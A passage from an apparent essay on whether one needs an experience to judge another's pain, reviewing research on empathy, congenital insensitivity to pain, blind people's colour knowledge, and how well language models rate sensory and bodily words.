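How much the judge's own experience helps depends on r, which is 0 for two people picked at random because the average already includes whatever everyone shares. It rises only when judge and target have something in common that affects the pain, such as the same kind of fracture. A reader can also look for accounts by people with that fracture. Suppose the resemblance comes entirely from belonging to some group, and the reader has n reports from the same group. Her error is 4(1 − r)(1 + 1/n). For n = 1 this is 8(1 − r), the same as for the judge's own rating, so having had the experience helps as much as one report from someone equally like the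 target. With very many reports the reader's error approaches 4(1 − r). Whenever r is between 0 and 1, this is lower than 4(1 − r²), the error for someone who knows only her own case and the overall average.

That assumes the reports are honest and typical. If people mostly write about wrists that hurt unusually badly, and the average they report is 2 points too high, the squared error for a reader of ten thousand accounts rises by 4, to 8. That is the same error she would get by relying on one stranger picked at random, and reading another ten thousand accounts will not reduce it.

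The formulas also reduce an experience to one number, but a woman who has broken her wrist remembers which hours were worst, what she couldn't do and what she would have given up for a night's sleep. She can also imagine the injury in a situation nobody has described, such as looking after twins with one hand in plaster. The reader would have to piece together an answer from separate accounts of wearing a cast and looking after twins. This is the best argument for experience, and its strength depends on how accurate such imagining is.

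### Predicting one's own feelings

People make systematic errors even when predicting their own reactions, which should be the easiest to simulate because the predictor and the target share a body and a history. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review an error they call the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly they will react to a future event and how long the reaction will last, even when they know roughly what the event will involve.

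People make the opposite error with bodily cravings. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and addicts who have just injected heroin underestimate how much they will crave it when they can't get it. The addicts have felt that craving before, so lack of experience doesn't explain their error. They can remember that it was terrible, but they can't recreate the feeling.

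People seem to mispredict life with an illness partly because they don't expect to get used to it. Walsh and Ayton (2009) cite work in which exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias in their forecasts about health conditions. Someone imagining life with Mrs. L's arthritis might therefore overestimate how miserable the years would be. If they are comfortable while imagining it, they might also underestimate how bad a single transfer from bed to chair is.

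Another person's report can predict one's feelings better than one's own imagination can. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, describes an experiment with five-minute speed dates. Time reported that each woman saw either a photograph and short profile of the man she was about to meet or only the rating that another woman had given her date with him. The women who saw only the rating predicted their enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the improvement at 30 to 60 percent. Participants had expected the profile to be more useful.

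The experiments were small, with 25 and 88 people making predictions, and a photograph and a list of favourite films provide little information for a simulation. A woman who had already spent an evening with the man would have needed a stranger's rating less.

### Judges who had been through it

The most direct test is to have people with and without an experience judge someone who is going through it. Israelashvili and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had done this, published by Sara Hodges and her colleagues in 2010. Sixty women watched videos of new mothers talking; twenty of the viewers had just had their first baby, twenty were pregnant with their first, and twenty had never been pregnant. The viewers who were new mothers showed more empathic concern and said they understood the women better, but they were no better at guessing what a particular woman was thinking. They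 were more accurate only than the women who had never been pregnant, and only at guessing attitudes typical of new mothers in general, which a person could also learn by talking to a few new mothers.

With only twenty women in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so it may have missed a modest advantage. Hodges and her colleagues also found that how understood the mothers in the videos felt seemed to depend partly on whether they knew the viewer had a child.

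Lewis, Hodges and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Minds*, used some of the same videos to study where accuracy comes from. Their judges were 161 undergraduates with an average age just under 20, few of whom are likely to have had children. The video stopped at moments when the mother had reported having a thought, and the student wrote down what it might have been. Coders then scored how well the two matched, and the average was 24 out of 100. The researchers also compared the students' guesses with the wrong thoughts. Guesses scored 20 against a thought the same mother had at another moment, and 17 against a different mother's thought. Most of what the students got right therefore came from a general idea of what new mothers think about, much as the prediction in the wrist example relies mostly on a known average when r is low. The students did best when both their guess and the mother's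 thought were typical.

*Different faces of empathy* found that people with similar experience were worse at judging another person's emotions, the opposite of what Israelashvili and colleagues had expected. In four studies with 803 participants in total, Americans recruited online watched young women describe something painful from their own lives, such as signs that a partner was cheating or a parent's illness. Participants rated how strongly each woman felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and how familiar the experience was to them. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the emotion ratings with the woman's own. Across the four studies combined, each additional standard deviation of familiarity was associated with a drop in accuracy of 0.37 standard deviations.

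In the first two studies, knowing someone else who had been through it counted as familiarity. The researchers preregistered the last two, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. In these, they asked only about first-hand experience, used new videos and found the same thing. In the fourth study, participants with similar experience felt more distress while watching, which accounted for part of their lower accuracy. They also felt more concern, which was associated with slightly better accuracy. An experiment within the second study gives some support to the idea that people's own feelings make their judgments less accurate. Participants who first rated how they themselves would feel then rated the women's emotions higher and less accurately.

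Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every scale. They would report a lot of familiarity and also exaggerate the women's emotions, so they would look experienced but inaccurate. The regressions in the paper's main text do not adjust for this habit. Careless participants could produce a similar pattern in the first study, where average familiarity was only 1.9 out of 6. Anyone clicking at random would tend to report more experience than average and judge less accurately. Carelessness is a less likely explanation in the preregistered studies, where average familiarity was close to the middle of the scale and the researchers excluded participants who had rushed or failed both attention checks.

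*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* avoids the problem of high raters by measuring accuracy with a correlation, which, as with Ruiz's ratings, isn't affected by whether someone's numbers run high. Young women moved a slider to show how a speaker was feeling from second to second, and the researchers correlated its position with the speaker's own ratings over 279 seconds. The 31 women who said they had been through something similar were still less accurate than the 41 who had not. They also got about three fewer of the story's 66 facts right when they retold it, which fits the idea that they were thinking partly about their own past. But there was only one speaker, and both results were only just statistically significant, so a second story could easily have given different results.

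The four studies count against the Perception-Action Model in its strict form, which implies that people without an experience should judge it much less accurately than people with it. They did not do much worse in any of the studies. This doesn't show that going through something makes a person a worse judge of it, because nobody can randomly assign participants to have had a cheating partner, and those who have had one may differ in other ways. The studies also measured accuracy against the speaker's own report, which the speaker in the first study gave about a year after making the video.

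The studies are less informative about severe suffering. One video was about trouble with an internship, which is much milder than the pain of a kidney stone. Every judge also had some relevant experience to draw on. A student who has never had a baby has still been exhausted and frightened at some point, so she has what Cath calls silver knowledge of much of what a new mother describes.

### Imagining and asking

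Experience is supposed to help by informing the imagination, so it matters whether imagining another person's situation makes predictions more accurate. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley report 25 experiments in which some participants were told to put themselves in another person's place and others were not. The tasks included reading emotions from photographs of eyes, spotting fake smiles and predicting which activities a partner would enjoy. In a survey about eight of these tests, 68% of people expected the instruction to improve accuracy. Across all the experiments, the instruction reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations.

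The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, predicted how far the other would agree with 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. One group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Another spent five minutes asking the partner about the statements, and a third used whatever method they liked. The average error was 0.88 points for those who asked, 1.46 for those who used their own method, and 1.71 for those who imagined the partner's day.

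Predictors unsurprisingly did better after hearing the answers, although they heard them in words and still had to turn them into numbers. When they could ask about only half of the statements, they improved only on that half. More surprisingly, they had little sense of how accurate they were. The groups didn't differ reliably in confidence, and on average people thought they had got about 14 of the 20 answers exactly right when they had got about 6.

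The experiments test the effect of telling people to imagine, and those who received no instruction were probably doing some imagining already. The results therefore show that trying harder at simulation adds nothing, not that simulation is useless. They also may not apply to pain, which is not much like an opinion about a consumer product.

The couples also provide a rough check on how far people should project their own views onto others. According to Eyal and colleagues, Hoch's *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987) found that married couples would have predicted each other better by assuming that their partner agreed with them completely. This amounts to using one's own case without discounting it, which works well when r is high. It would have worked badly in the newer experiment. The opinions of predictors who used their own method differed from their partners' by 1.77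 points on average, so assuming complete agreement would have been less accurate than the guesses they actually made. They evidently knew things about their partners that they had not learned from introspection.

### Having coped with it oneself

Experience may increase empathic concern more than accuracy, as it seemed to in the study of new mothers. Several earlier findings also suggest this. Adults who had had acne felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne, and people who had been abused as children were more likely to say they would step in if they saw a child being abused. In *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, participants listened to a rape victim talking with her therapist, and those who had been abused themselves showed more empathy for her.

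Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, tested how having been through an ordeal affects compassion for someone who fails to cope with it. They approached 54 people who had signed up to jump into icy water in Chicago in March, and gave them a story about a man called Pat, who badly wants to do the plunge but can't bear the cold and goes home. Half read it just before their own plunge, and half within a week afterwards. On a seven-point scale, the people who had already jumped felt less compassion for Pat (3.5 against 4.6) and more contempt (3.0 against 1.9).

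Those who read the story beforehand were in the waiting room, about to get very cold, which may have made them unusually sympathetic to Pat. Two further studies also included people who were going through the ordeal at the time. In one, 135 students judged an employee who gave up halfway through an exhausting memory test. Students who had taken the same test a week earlier rated his competence at 42 out of 100, those who had never taken it at 47, and those who were taking it at the time at 54. In the other, 227 Americans read about an unemployed man who turns to selling drugs. People who had been unemployed in the past felt the least compassion for him (4.4 out of 7), compared with 4.8 for those who had never been unemployed and 5.2 for those who were currently unemployed.

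In both studies the main test compared the people who had got through the hardship with the other two groups combined. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 42 and 47 more than one time in ten. The evidence that past sufferers are harsher than people who never suffered is therefore weaker than the evidence that people suffering now are kinder than past sufferers.

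In a fourth study, people who had been through an ordeal were harsher than others on someone who did not cope with it, but more favourable towards someone who did. The fifth found that people expect those who have been through something to be the most forgiving. *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers* (Livne‐Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo, 2024) reports a similar effect for distress at work.

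Ruttan and colleagues attribute the effect to memory. People remember that they were out of work and that they got through it, but they can't recall the misery itself, so it comes to seem manageable. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. People who had once been unemployed averaged 4.6 out of 7 when asked how far they agreed that unemployment is hard to overcome, compared with 5.0 for those who had never been unemployed and 5.5 for those who were unemployed at the time. The study doesn't show which group was most accurate. But if pain works the same way, an aide who has recovered from a bad hip might think Mrs. L's hip is easier to live with than an aide whose hip hurts today would, though both would say they know what it is like.

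## People who lack an experience: pain, colour, fear

Even an aide who remembers her own hip pain as milder than it was has something to compare Mrs. L's pain with. A few people have never felt pain, so their judgments of other people's injuries are a more direct test of whether experience is necessary.

### Never having felt pain

Schon, Parker and Woods know of fewer than 30 people in the UK who have been unable to feel pain since birth (*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, 2018). Faulty genes stop their nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, from working or developing. The rest of the nervous system is usually normal, so they feel touch and vibration and know where their limbs are. Doctors can test for the condition by pressing a pen onto the nail bed with 5 to 10 kilograms of pressure, which most people would find very hard to bear. Without pain to warn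 them, people with the condition bite their tongues, scar their corneas and break bones. They can probably still cry when they are upset. The insensitivity isn't always complete, since members of one family with an unusual mutation feel headaches, back pain and the pain of childbirth.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, gave twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain three tests of how they judged other people's pain. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the researchers first confirmed the insensitivity by applying long pinpricks, strong pressure, pinching, and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C to the face and all four limbs. None of the twelve grimaced or pulled away.

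In one test, participants read descriptions of situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone. The patients' ratings did not differ from those of a large comparison group who feel pain normally. In another test, participants judged pain from facial expressions, and the two groups again gave very similar answers.

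The remaining test used clips from the website Stupidvideos.com, in which a skateboarder lands on his back, a gymnast drops from the horizontal bar and a boxer badly hurts an ankle. Viewers could see the accident but could not see the person's face or hear any cries. The patients rated the pain in these clips significantly lower than the comparison group did. They also disagreed more among themselves and reacted with less distress.

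The patients may have judged the pain of the dental drilling well and the gymnast's pain poorly because they had often heard people describe drilling, but nobody had told them how much that particular fall hurt. They had to estimate it from the height and the way she landed, which other people learn to do partly from their own falls. This fits Lewis's Vegemite example, in which having tasted something helps most when there are few reports of it.

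Another explanation is that the patients did have relevant experience, of falls that hadn't hurt, and it misled them. In the wrist example, where the average rating is 5 and the variance is 4, someone who goes by her own painless fracture and guesses 0 has an expected squared error of 25 + 4, or 29. If she ignores her own case and guesses the average, the expected squared error is 4. If she adjusts her guess only slightly towards her own case, to 4, it rises to 5. A program without a body has never had a painless fall, so it might avoid the patients' mistake if this explanation is right.

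The study also had no pain ratings from the people hurt in the clips. Danziger and colleagues regard the patients' low ratings as underestimates, which is plausible for a severe ankle injury, but the study compares the patients only with other viewers. Those viewers may have exaggerated, as participants did in Israelashvili's second study after rating how they themselves would feel. With only twelve patients, the study would probably have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation, so the similar results for words and faces rule out only a large gap.

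Participants also completed a questionnaire on how readily they share other people's emotions, and the two groups had similar scores. Patients who scored higher saw more pain in both the faces and the clips, but in the comparison group the scores were unrelated to pain judgements. Perhaps someone who has felt pain easily recognises that a bad fall hurts, while a patient has to be interested enough in other people to work that out. But in a group of twelve, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and one or two unusual people can push it that high. The correlation also concerns how much pain the patients saw, not how accurately they judged it.

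### A second route to the same judgement

Three years later Danziger, with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron, scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without it. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the participants watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. The researchers focused mainly on the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which are active both when a person is in pain and when she sees someone else in pain. Many researchers had taken this overlap as evidence that observers use their own pain system to simulate the other person's pain.

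Danziger's team expected these regions to respond less in the patients, as they explain in a passage reproduced in Shock MD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). Instead, the regions responded similarly in both groups. "We saw the contrary," Danziger told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*.

The researchers concluded that activity in these regions does not necessarily mean that an observer is using her own pain circuits. It may reflect how upsetting the scene is. Both regions are also involved in grief and the pain of social exclusion, which the patients could have experienced. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions a less emotional explanation, that the regions respond to anything important enough to attract attention.

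The team had also predicted that patients would rely more on regions along the brain's midline, which people use to work out how a situation looks and feels to someone else. The results were closer to this prediction. *Walking a fine line* reports that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in some of these regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In the comparison group, midline activity showed little relation to empathy. Danziger thought the patients came to understand others' pain through emotional perspective-taking, and described the process as "far from automatic".

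In the comparison group, people with more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex also showed more physical arousal, but the patients did not show this link. *Pain suffering and the self* describes a similar pattern in people born without a limb. Seeing another person's injury to that limb activates their anterior insula, but they seem to rely on inference to understand what the person feels.

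The scans are weaker evidence about people who feel pain normally, because a brain that developed without pain may handle other people's pain unusually. When hypnosis dulled pain in people who feel it normally, it also weakened their brains' responses to pain in others, so the two do seem to be connected for them. The scanner also couldn't measure the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for emotion, where Danziger thought mirroring of pain might still occur. These limits don't count against a second route in the patients themselves, who judged pain from faces about as well as anyone and must have had some way of doing so.

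### Colour without sight

Blindness from birth is much more common than insensitivity to pain, so researchers have been able to study blind people's knowledge of colour in more detail. Like pain, colour has no close equivalent in the other senses. John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" was the name of a texture.

Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that the colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Jackson thought Mary could learn relations of this sort from lectures. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind since early in life even judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

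In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested whether blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them. The researchers asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They then calculated how often each group put each pair of animals together, and correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

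Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape. If blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it was the easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly used the same words, whereas their labels for shapes were long and inconsistent.

The blind participants' errors suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, as one might guess from knowing that most land mammals are furry. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight, as when most blind participants said that sharks have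 scales, as fish generally do, and most sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

This method works badly for colour because an animal's kind reveals little about what colour it is. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The method may work better for the reasons why things have their colours, which Kim, Bedny and colleagues studied in 2021. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the 20 blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. Yet both groups thought that two strawberries, or two stop signs, would probably be the same colour, and that two books probably wouldn't.

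Blind and sighted participants also reasoned alike about objects nobody had ever seen. The researchers described an imaginary island with its own objects, such as green gems used for power, and asked how likely the next object of the same type was to be the same colour. Both groups again expected natural objects of the same type to match, and they expected the same of manufactured objects whose colour had a purpose. When asked why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

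So Locke had the difficulty nearly backwards. Many of the blind participants did not know the simple fact about bananas, perhaps only because it is of little use to them, but they understood what colours are for about as well as sighted people did. People can also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, someone who has never felt pain might know, if asked, that moving Mrs. L hurts her, but not think of it when drawing up the bathing schedule.

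A person can infer some facts about pain from a general understanding of injury, but not others. Anyone who knows that pain protects damaged tissue can work out that a broken wrist hurts more when it moves. But a person who judged pain by the size of the injury would badly underestimate the pain of a kidney stone a few millimetres across. She would have to learn how painful kidney stones are from someone who had passed one or had listened to someone who had.

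Language models have less trouble with isolated facts, because they can retain far more of them than a person can. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues compared blind and sighted people with a 2023 version of GPT-4 trained only on text. The model could identify axolotls as pink. The main task was to estimate how many colours an object would have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the 60 objects, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers.

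The 19 blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual sighted participants, and the same with those of blind participants. Like both human groups, it gave more colours to objects on which colour serves a purpose. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had learned why makers use colour or was imitating people who know. The model's explanations can't settle this, because they can refer to experiences it never had. When the researchers asked why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its answer began "Most I've seen".

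### Losing fear and disgust

Evidence from some patients with brain damage seems to support the opposite conclusion. These patients have lost an emotion, or feel it much less than they used to, and have also become bad at recognising it in other people's faces. Goldman and the philosopher Chandra Sripada called these "paired deficits" and argued that simulation explains them. If people recognise fear in a face by producing a trace of fear in themselves, anything that destroys their capacity for fear should also impair their ability to recognise it.

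The best-known case is SM, a woman who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. *The independence of expression and identity in face-processing* describes her problem with facial expressions as specific to fear. When Justin Feinstein and colleagues later showed her live snakes, horror films and a haunted house, she reported hardly any fear. The standard case for disgust is NK, a man with damage to the left insula and nearby structures. Andrew Calder and colleagues reported in 2000 that he had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices, and that his questionnaire answers suggested he felt less of it than other people. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* notes that researchers have also reported both reduced fear and poor recognition of fear in psychopathy.

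In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues offered a different explanation for SM's difficulty with faces. They tracked her gaze and found that she did not look at people's eyes in the normal way. Wide eyes are the main sign of fear in a face, so she was missing the most useful evidence. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. Her capacity for fear had not changed, so feeling fear in the ordinary way can't be necessary for recognising it. The amygdala may normally help to direct gaze to the eyes, in which case losing it would impair recognition without any failure of simulation.

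SM could still feel fear. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had her inhale air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and she panicked, as did two other patients with similar damage. SM had lost her fear of threats in the world around her, but not all fear, so the pairing is less exact than it first seemed.

The evidence on which brain regions matter is mixed. In people with frontotemporal dementia, *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* linked poor recognition of fear to the right amygdala and poor recognition of disgust to the left insula, as the original cases suggest. But *Impaired Emotion Recognition after Left Hemispheric Stroke* describes a detective who became very bad at recognising fear after a stroke that damaged part of the left insula, the region associated with disgust in NK. The stroke also damaged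 nearby areas, so the insula may not have been responsible.

In *Case of Asperger's Syndrome and Lesion of the Right Amygdala*, the patient recognised only 2 out of 10 fearful faces, but did equally badly with angry ones. Fear is also one of the harder expressions to recognise. Healthy young adults recognise about 7.8 out of 10 fearful faces and 9.9 out of 10 happy ones, so a general weakness in reading faces can look like a specific problem with fear.

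Loss of an emotion and poor recognition of it do sometimes occur together, but this doesn't show that the first causes the second. One brain region may contribute to both, so damage to it could impair recognition directly rather than through the loss of emotion.

This problem is much smaller with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain, because the fault is in the nerves that carry pain signals to the brain. They have not felt pain, but the parts of their brains that interpret faces are uninjured. If recognising a feeling in someone's face required having had it, they should have been much worse than other people at recognising pain, and they weren't. This is better evidence than SM's case about the effect of missing an experience, though it comes from twelve people.

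### Missing one feeling and missing all of them

Everyone in these studies had a body and most of the usual feelings. Science News suggests that the patients in the scanner may have related the physical pain they saw to their own emotional pain. That would give them what Cath calls silver knowledge.

The results on colour raise a similar difficulty. Blind people agreed with sighted people more about shape than about colour, and they know shape through touch. Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, but not its colour, because they already knew shape through touch. Kim and colleagues prefer their own explanation, that people can infer an animal's shape from its kind, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out Locke's. If Locke was right, descriptions taught the blind participants most where they already had some experience, which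 a program without senses would lack.

The patients lacked only one kind of experience, and their other experiences may have helped them understand it. Their understanding therefore doesn't show that a learner with no experiences at all could do the same. A language model that feels nothing would have no experiences to draw on, although it has read far more descriptions of them than any person has.

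A system without feelings would also lack the ability to share others' emotions, which may have helped the patients. Those who reported sharing emotions most readily saw the most pain in other people. Such a system couldn't use the second route if it depends on the observer's own distress, but might be able to if it depends on reasoning about how things are for someone else. The scans can't show which it depends on, because the patients could both feel distress and reason about others.

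In the test closest to what a language model does, the patients rated written situations, and their ratings matched other people's. They may have relied largely on what they had heard and read about pain, which a model could also learn. But mosquito bites and dentists' drills are familiar examples, and even there the patients knew from their own lives what it is like to want something to stop.

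## What text teaches about bodily sensation

A language model that feels nothing has never wanted a sensation to stop, but it has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who have. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on how much of a sensation people can put into words. Some philosophers and linguists make the more basic objection that nobody could learn what words mean from other words alone.

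### Learning words from words

Grounding is the link between a word or concept and the perception, action or feeling it stands for. For most people, the word "sting" is grounded in the feeling of being stung. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a computer handles purely by their shapes could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition consists of more characters that the learner can't read. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this a merry-go-round, because nothing in the dictionary connects any character to the thing it stands for.

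*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that someone who already knows enough words can learn the rest from definitions, without linking each one directly to the world. A child who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" this way, but it is less clear that anyone could learn "painful" from definitions.

Harnad's argument was about an older kind of program, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues similarly that a language model trained only on form (the text itself) has no way to learn meaning. The argument's premises are that such a system encounters only words and that meaning requires a connection between words and something else. Even if both premises are true, they don't show that the system will predict badly.

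Suppose the woman with the Chinese dictionary also has ten thousand Chinese pain diaries. Each entry contains some text and a rating from 0 to 10 in ordinary digits. With enough patience, she could notice that the characters for "kidney stone" usually appear with an 8 or 9, and those for "bruise" with a 2. She could then predict the ratings in a diary she hadn't seen, without knowing that the diaries were about pain. The dictionary alone wouldn't let her do this, because it doesn't record what happened to anyone.

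Bender and Koller also make a claim about prediction. They say that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" (quoted in Chalmers 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). This would be true of pain if people's writing left out facts that affect how much things hurt. The woman with the diaries would then make mistakes that no further reading could correct. Unlike the claim about meaning, this one can be tested by comparing models' answers with people's.

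Chalmers argues that thought does not require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery, and sees no good reason it couldn't judge that one plus one is two, or think that it exists. If it could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama, because its use of the name would trace back through other people's words to Obama. But Chalmers accepts that it could not fully possess concepts such as "red" and "painful". It would have them only as Mary has "red" in her room, by relying on other people's use of the word or by knowing how red relates to other things.

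This concession matters much more for meaning than for prediction. A predictor mostly needs to know how pain relates to injuries, drugs, sleep and behaviour. Chalmers cites work by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues which suggests that models can learn such relations from text. In that work, models trained on text about colours represented the similarities between colours in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images.

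People may draw on sensory experience to understand what they read. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes experiments in which people read that someone hammered a nail into a wall or into a floor, and then say whether a pictured object was in the sentence. They tend to respond better when the nail in the picture points the way the sentence implies. Some researchers conclude that people understand the sentence by simulating what it describes. Others think people understand it first and the simulation is a by-product, in which case a model could understand the sentence just as well without simulating anything.

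### Rating words by sense and movement

For the Lancaster norms, psychologists asked 3,500 people to rate almost 40,000 English words. People rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. One of the senses is interoception, the sense of the body's inner state, through which people feel hunger or a racing heart. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), the interoceptive ratings also capture emotional experience.

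In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 of these words. When asked how strongly they experienced something, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly people experience it. The models also rated words on seven dimensions that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, including valence (how good or bad something is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is).

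The models did best on the seven non-sensory dimensions. GPT-4's ratings of valence correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no sign of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement.

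Suffering depends heavily on valence, or how good or bad something feels. If Grahek is right that pain consists of a sensation and an unpleasantness, then valence, which the models did best on, is the dimension closest to the unpleasantness. But knowing that people consider the word "migraine" negative is much easier than knowing how bad a particular person's migraine is.

The models differed widely on interoception. GPT-4 fell only 0.11 standard deviations short of the agreement between individual people, while GPT-3.5 fell short by 1.84, and Google's PaLM and Gemini by 3.46 and 4.06. This agreement is a modest standard because individual people predict each other poorly, as in the wrist example. A model could therefore meet it without capturing the average exactly.

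These models are old. The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, and the Google models were PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A check with the later DeepSeek-V3 gave results similar to GPT-4's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including several from 2026, on a different set of ratings of 751 nouns. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.87 with people's for colour, taste and smell, touch, shape and sound, but 0.39 for movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation for movement was only 0.12. Newer models have therefore closed much of the gap on the senses but not on movement. The human ratings are public, though, so some models may have seen them in training.

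The improvement on the senses doesn't seem to require learning from images. Qwen3 8B, a small model trained only on text, had an average correlation of 0.81 on the same five sensory dimensions and scored higher overall than a version that also handles images. Larger models also did much better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's correlation on the senses was −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 0.73 with 70 billion. Neither version has a body, so the lack of one can't explain the smaller version's failure.

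Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is harder. People may seldom describe their movements in detail, since a writer who mentions picking up a cup need not say what her fingers did. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. More detailed descriptions should improve the models' ratings if the first explanation is right, but may not if the second is.

### Adding people's answers

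Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether more data would help. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on a narrow task. The training data were people's ratings of 2,358 English words on all eleven Lancaster dimensions, or 25,938 examples. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

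They measured how closely the model and people agreed about which words are alike. For every pair of words, they calculated how different the two words' ratings were, once using people's ratings and once using the model's. The correlation between these two sets of differences rose from 0.19 before fine-tuning to 0.72 afterwards. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 on the English words.

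The fine-tuned model's ratings also improved on each of the eleven dimensions, including interoception. After fine-tuning, the lowest correlation with people's ratings was 0.56, for taste. Wu and colleagues think taste and smell improved least because people had rated most words close to zero on both, which left the model little to learn from.

Fine-tuning included no human ratings of the test words, so the model must have learned much of what it needed to rate them during its original training. A rating of "scream" can help a model rate "shout", but only if the model already represents the two as similar. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to turn information it already had into the ratings people give.

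If human ratings remove most of a learner's errors, those errors came from missing data or poor use of the data it had, and the learner didn't need a body to correct them. But the ratings, like much of the original text, came from people with bodies who were reporting what they experience. If nobody had ever felt pain, a model could not learn from text how much a burn hurts. The experiment therefore suggests that someone must have had the experience, but not necessarily the learner. It also leaves part of the gap unexplained, since 0.72 is well short of perfect agreement.

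The benefit depended on the form of the training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Its ratings improved far less, and on five of the eleven dimensions, including interoception, they were no better than before. The interoception result is unsurprising because none of the questions were about the inside of the body. But the ratings for hearing and smell didn't improve either, although the training covered both. If training on ratings transfers just as poorly to other tasks, a model could learn to rate "arthritis" as people do and still write the same care plan as before.

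### Having information and using it

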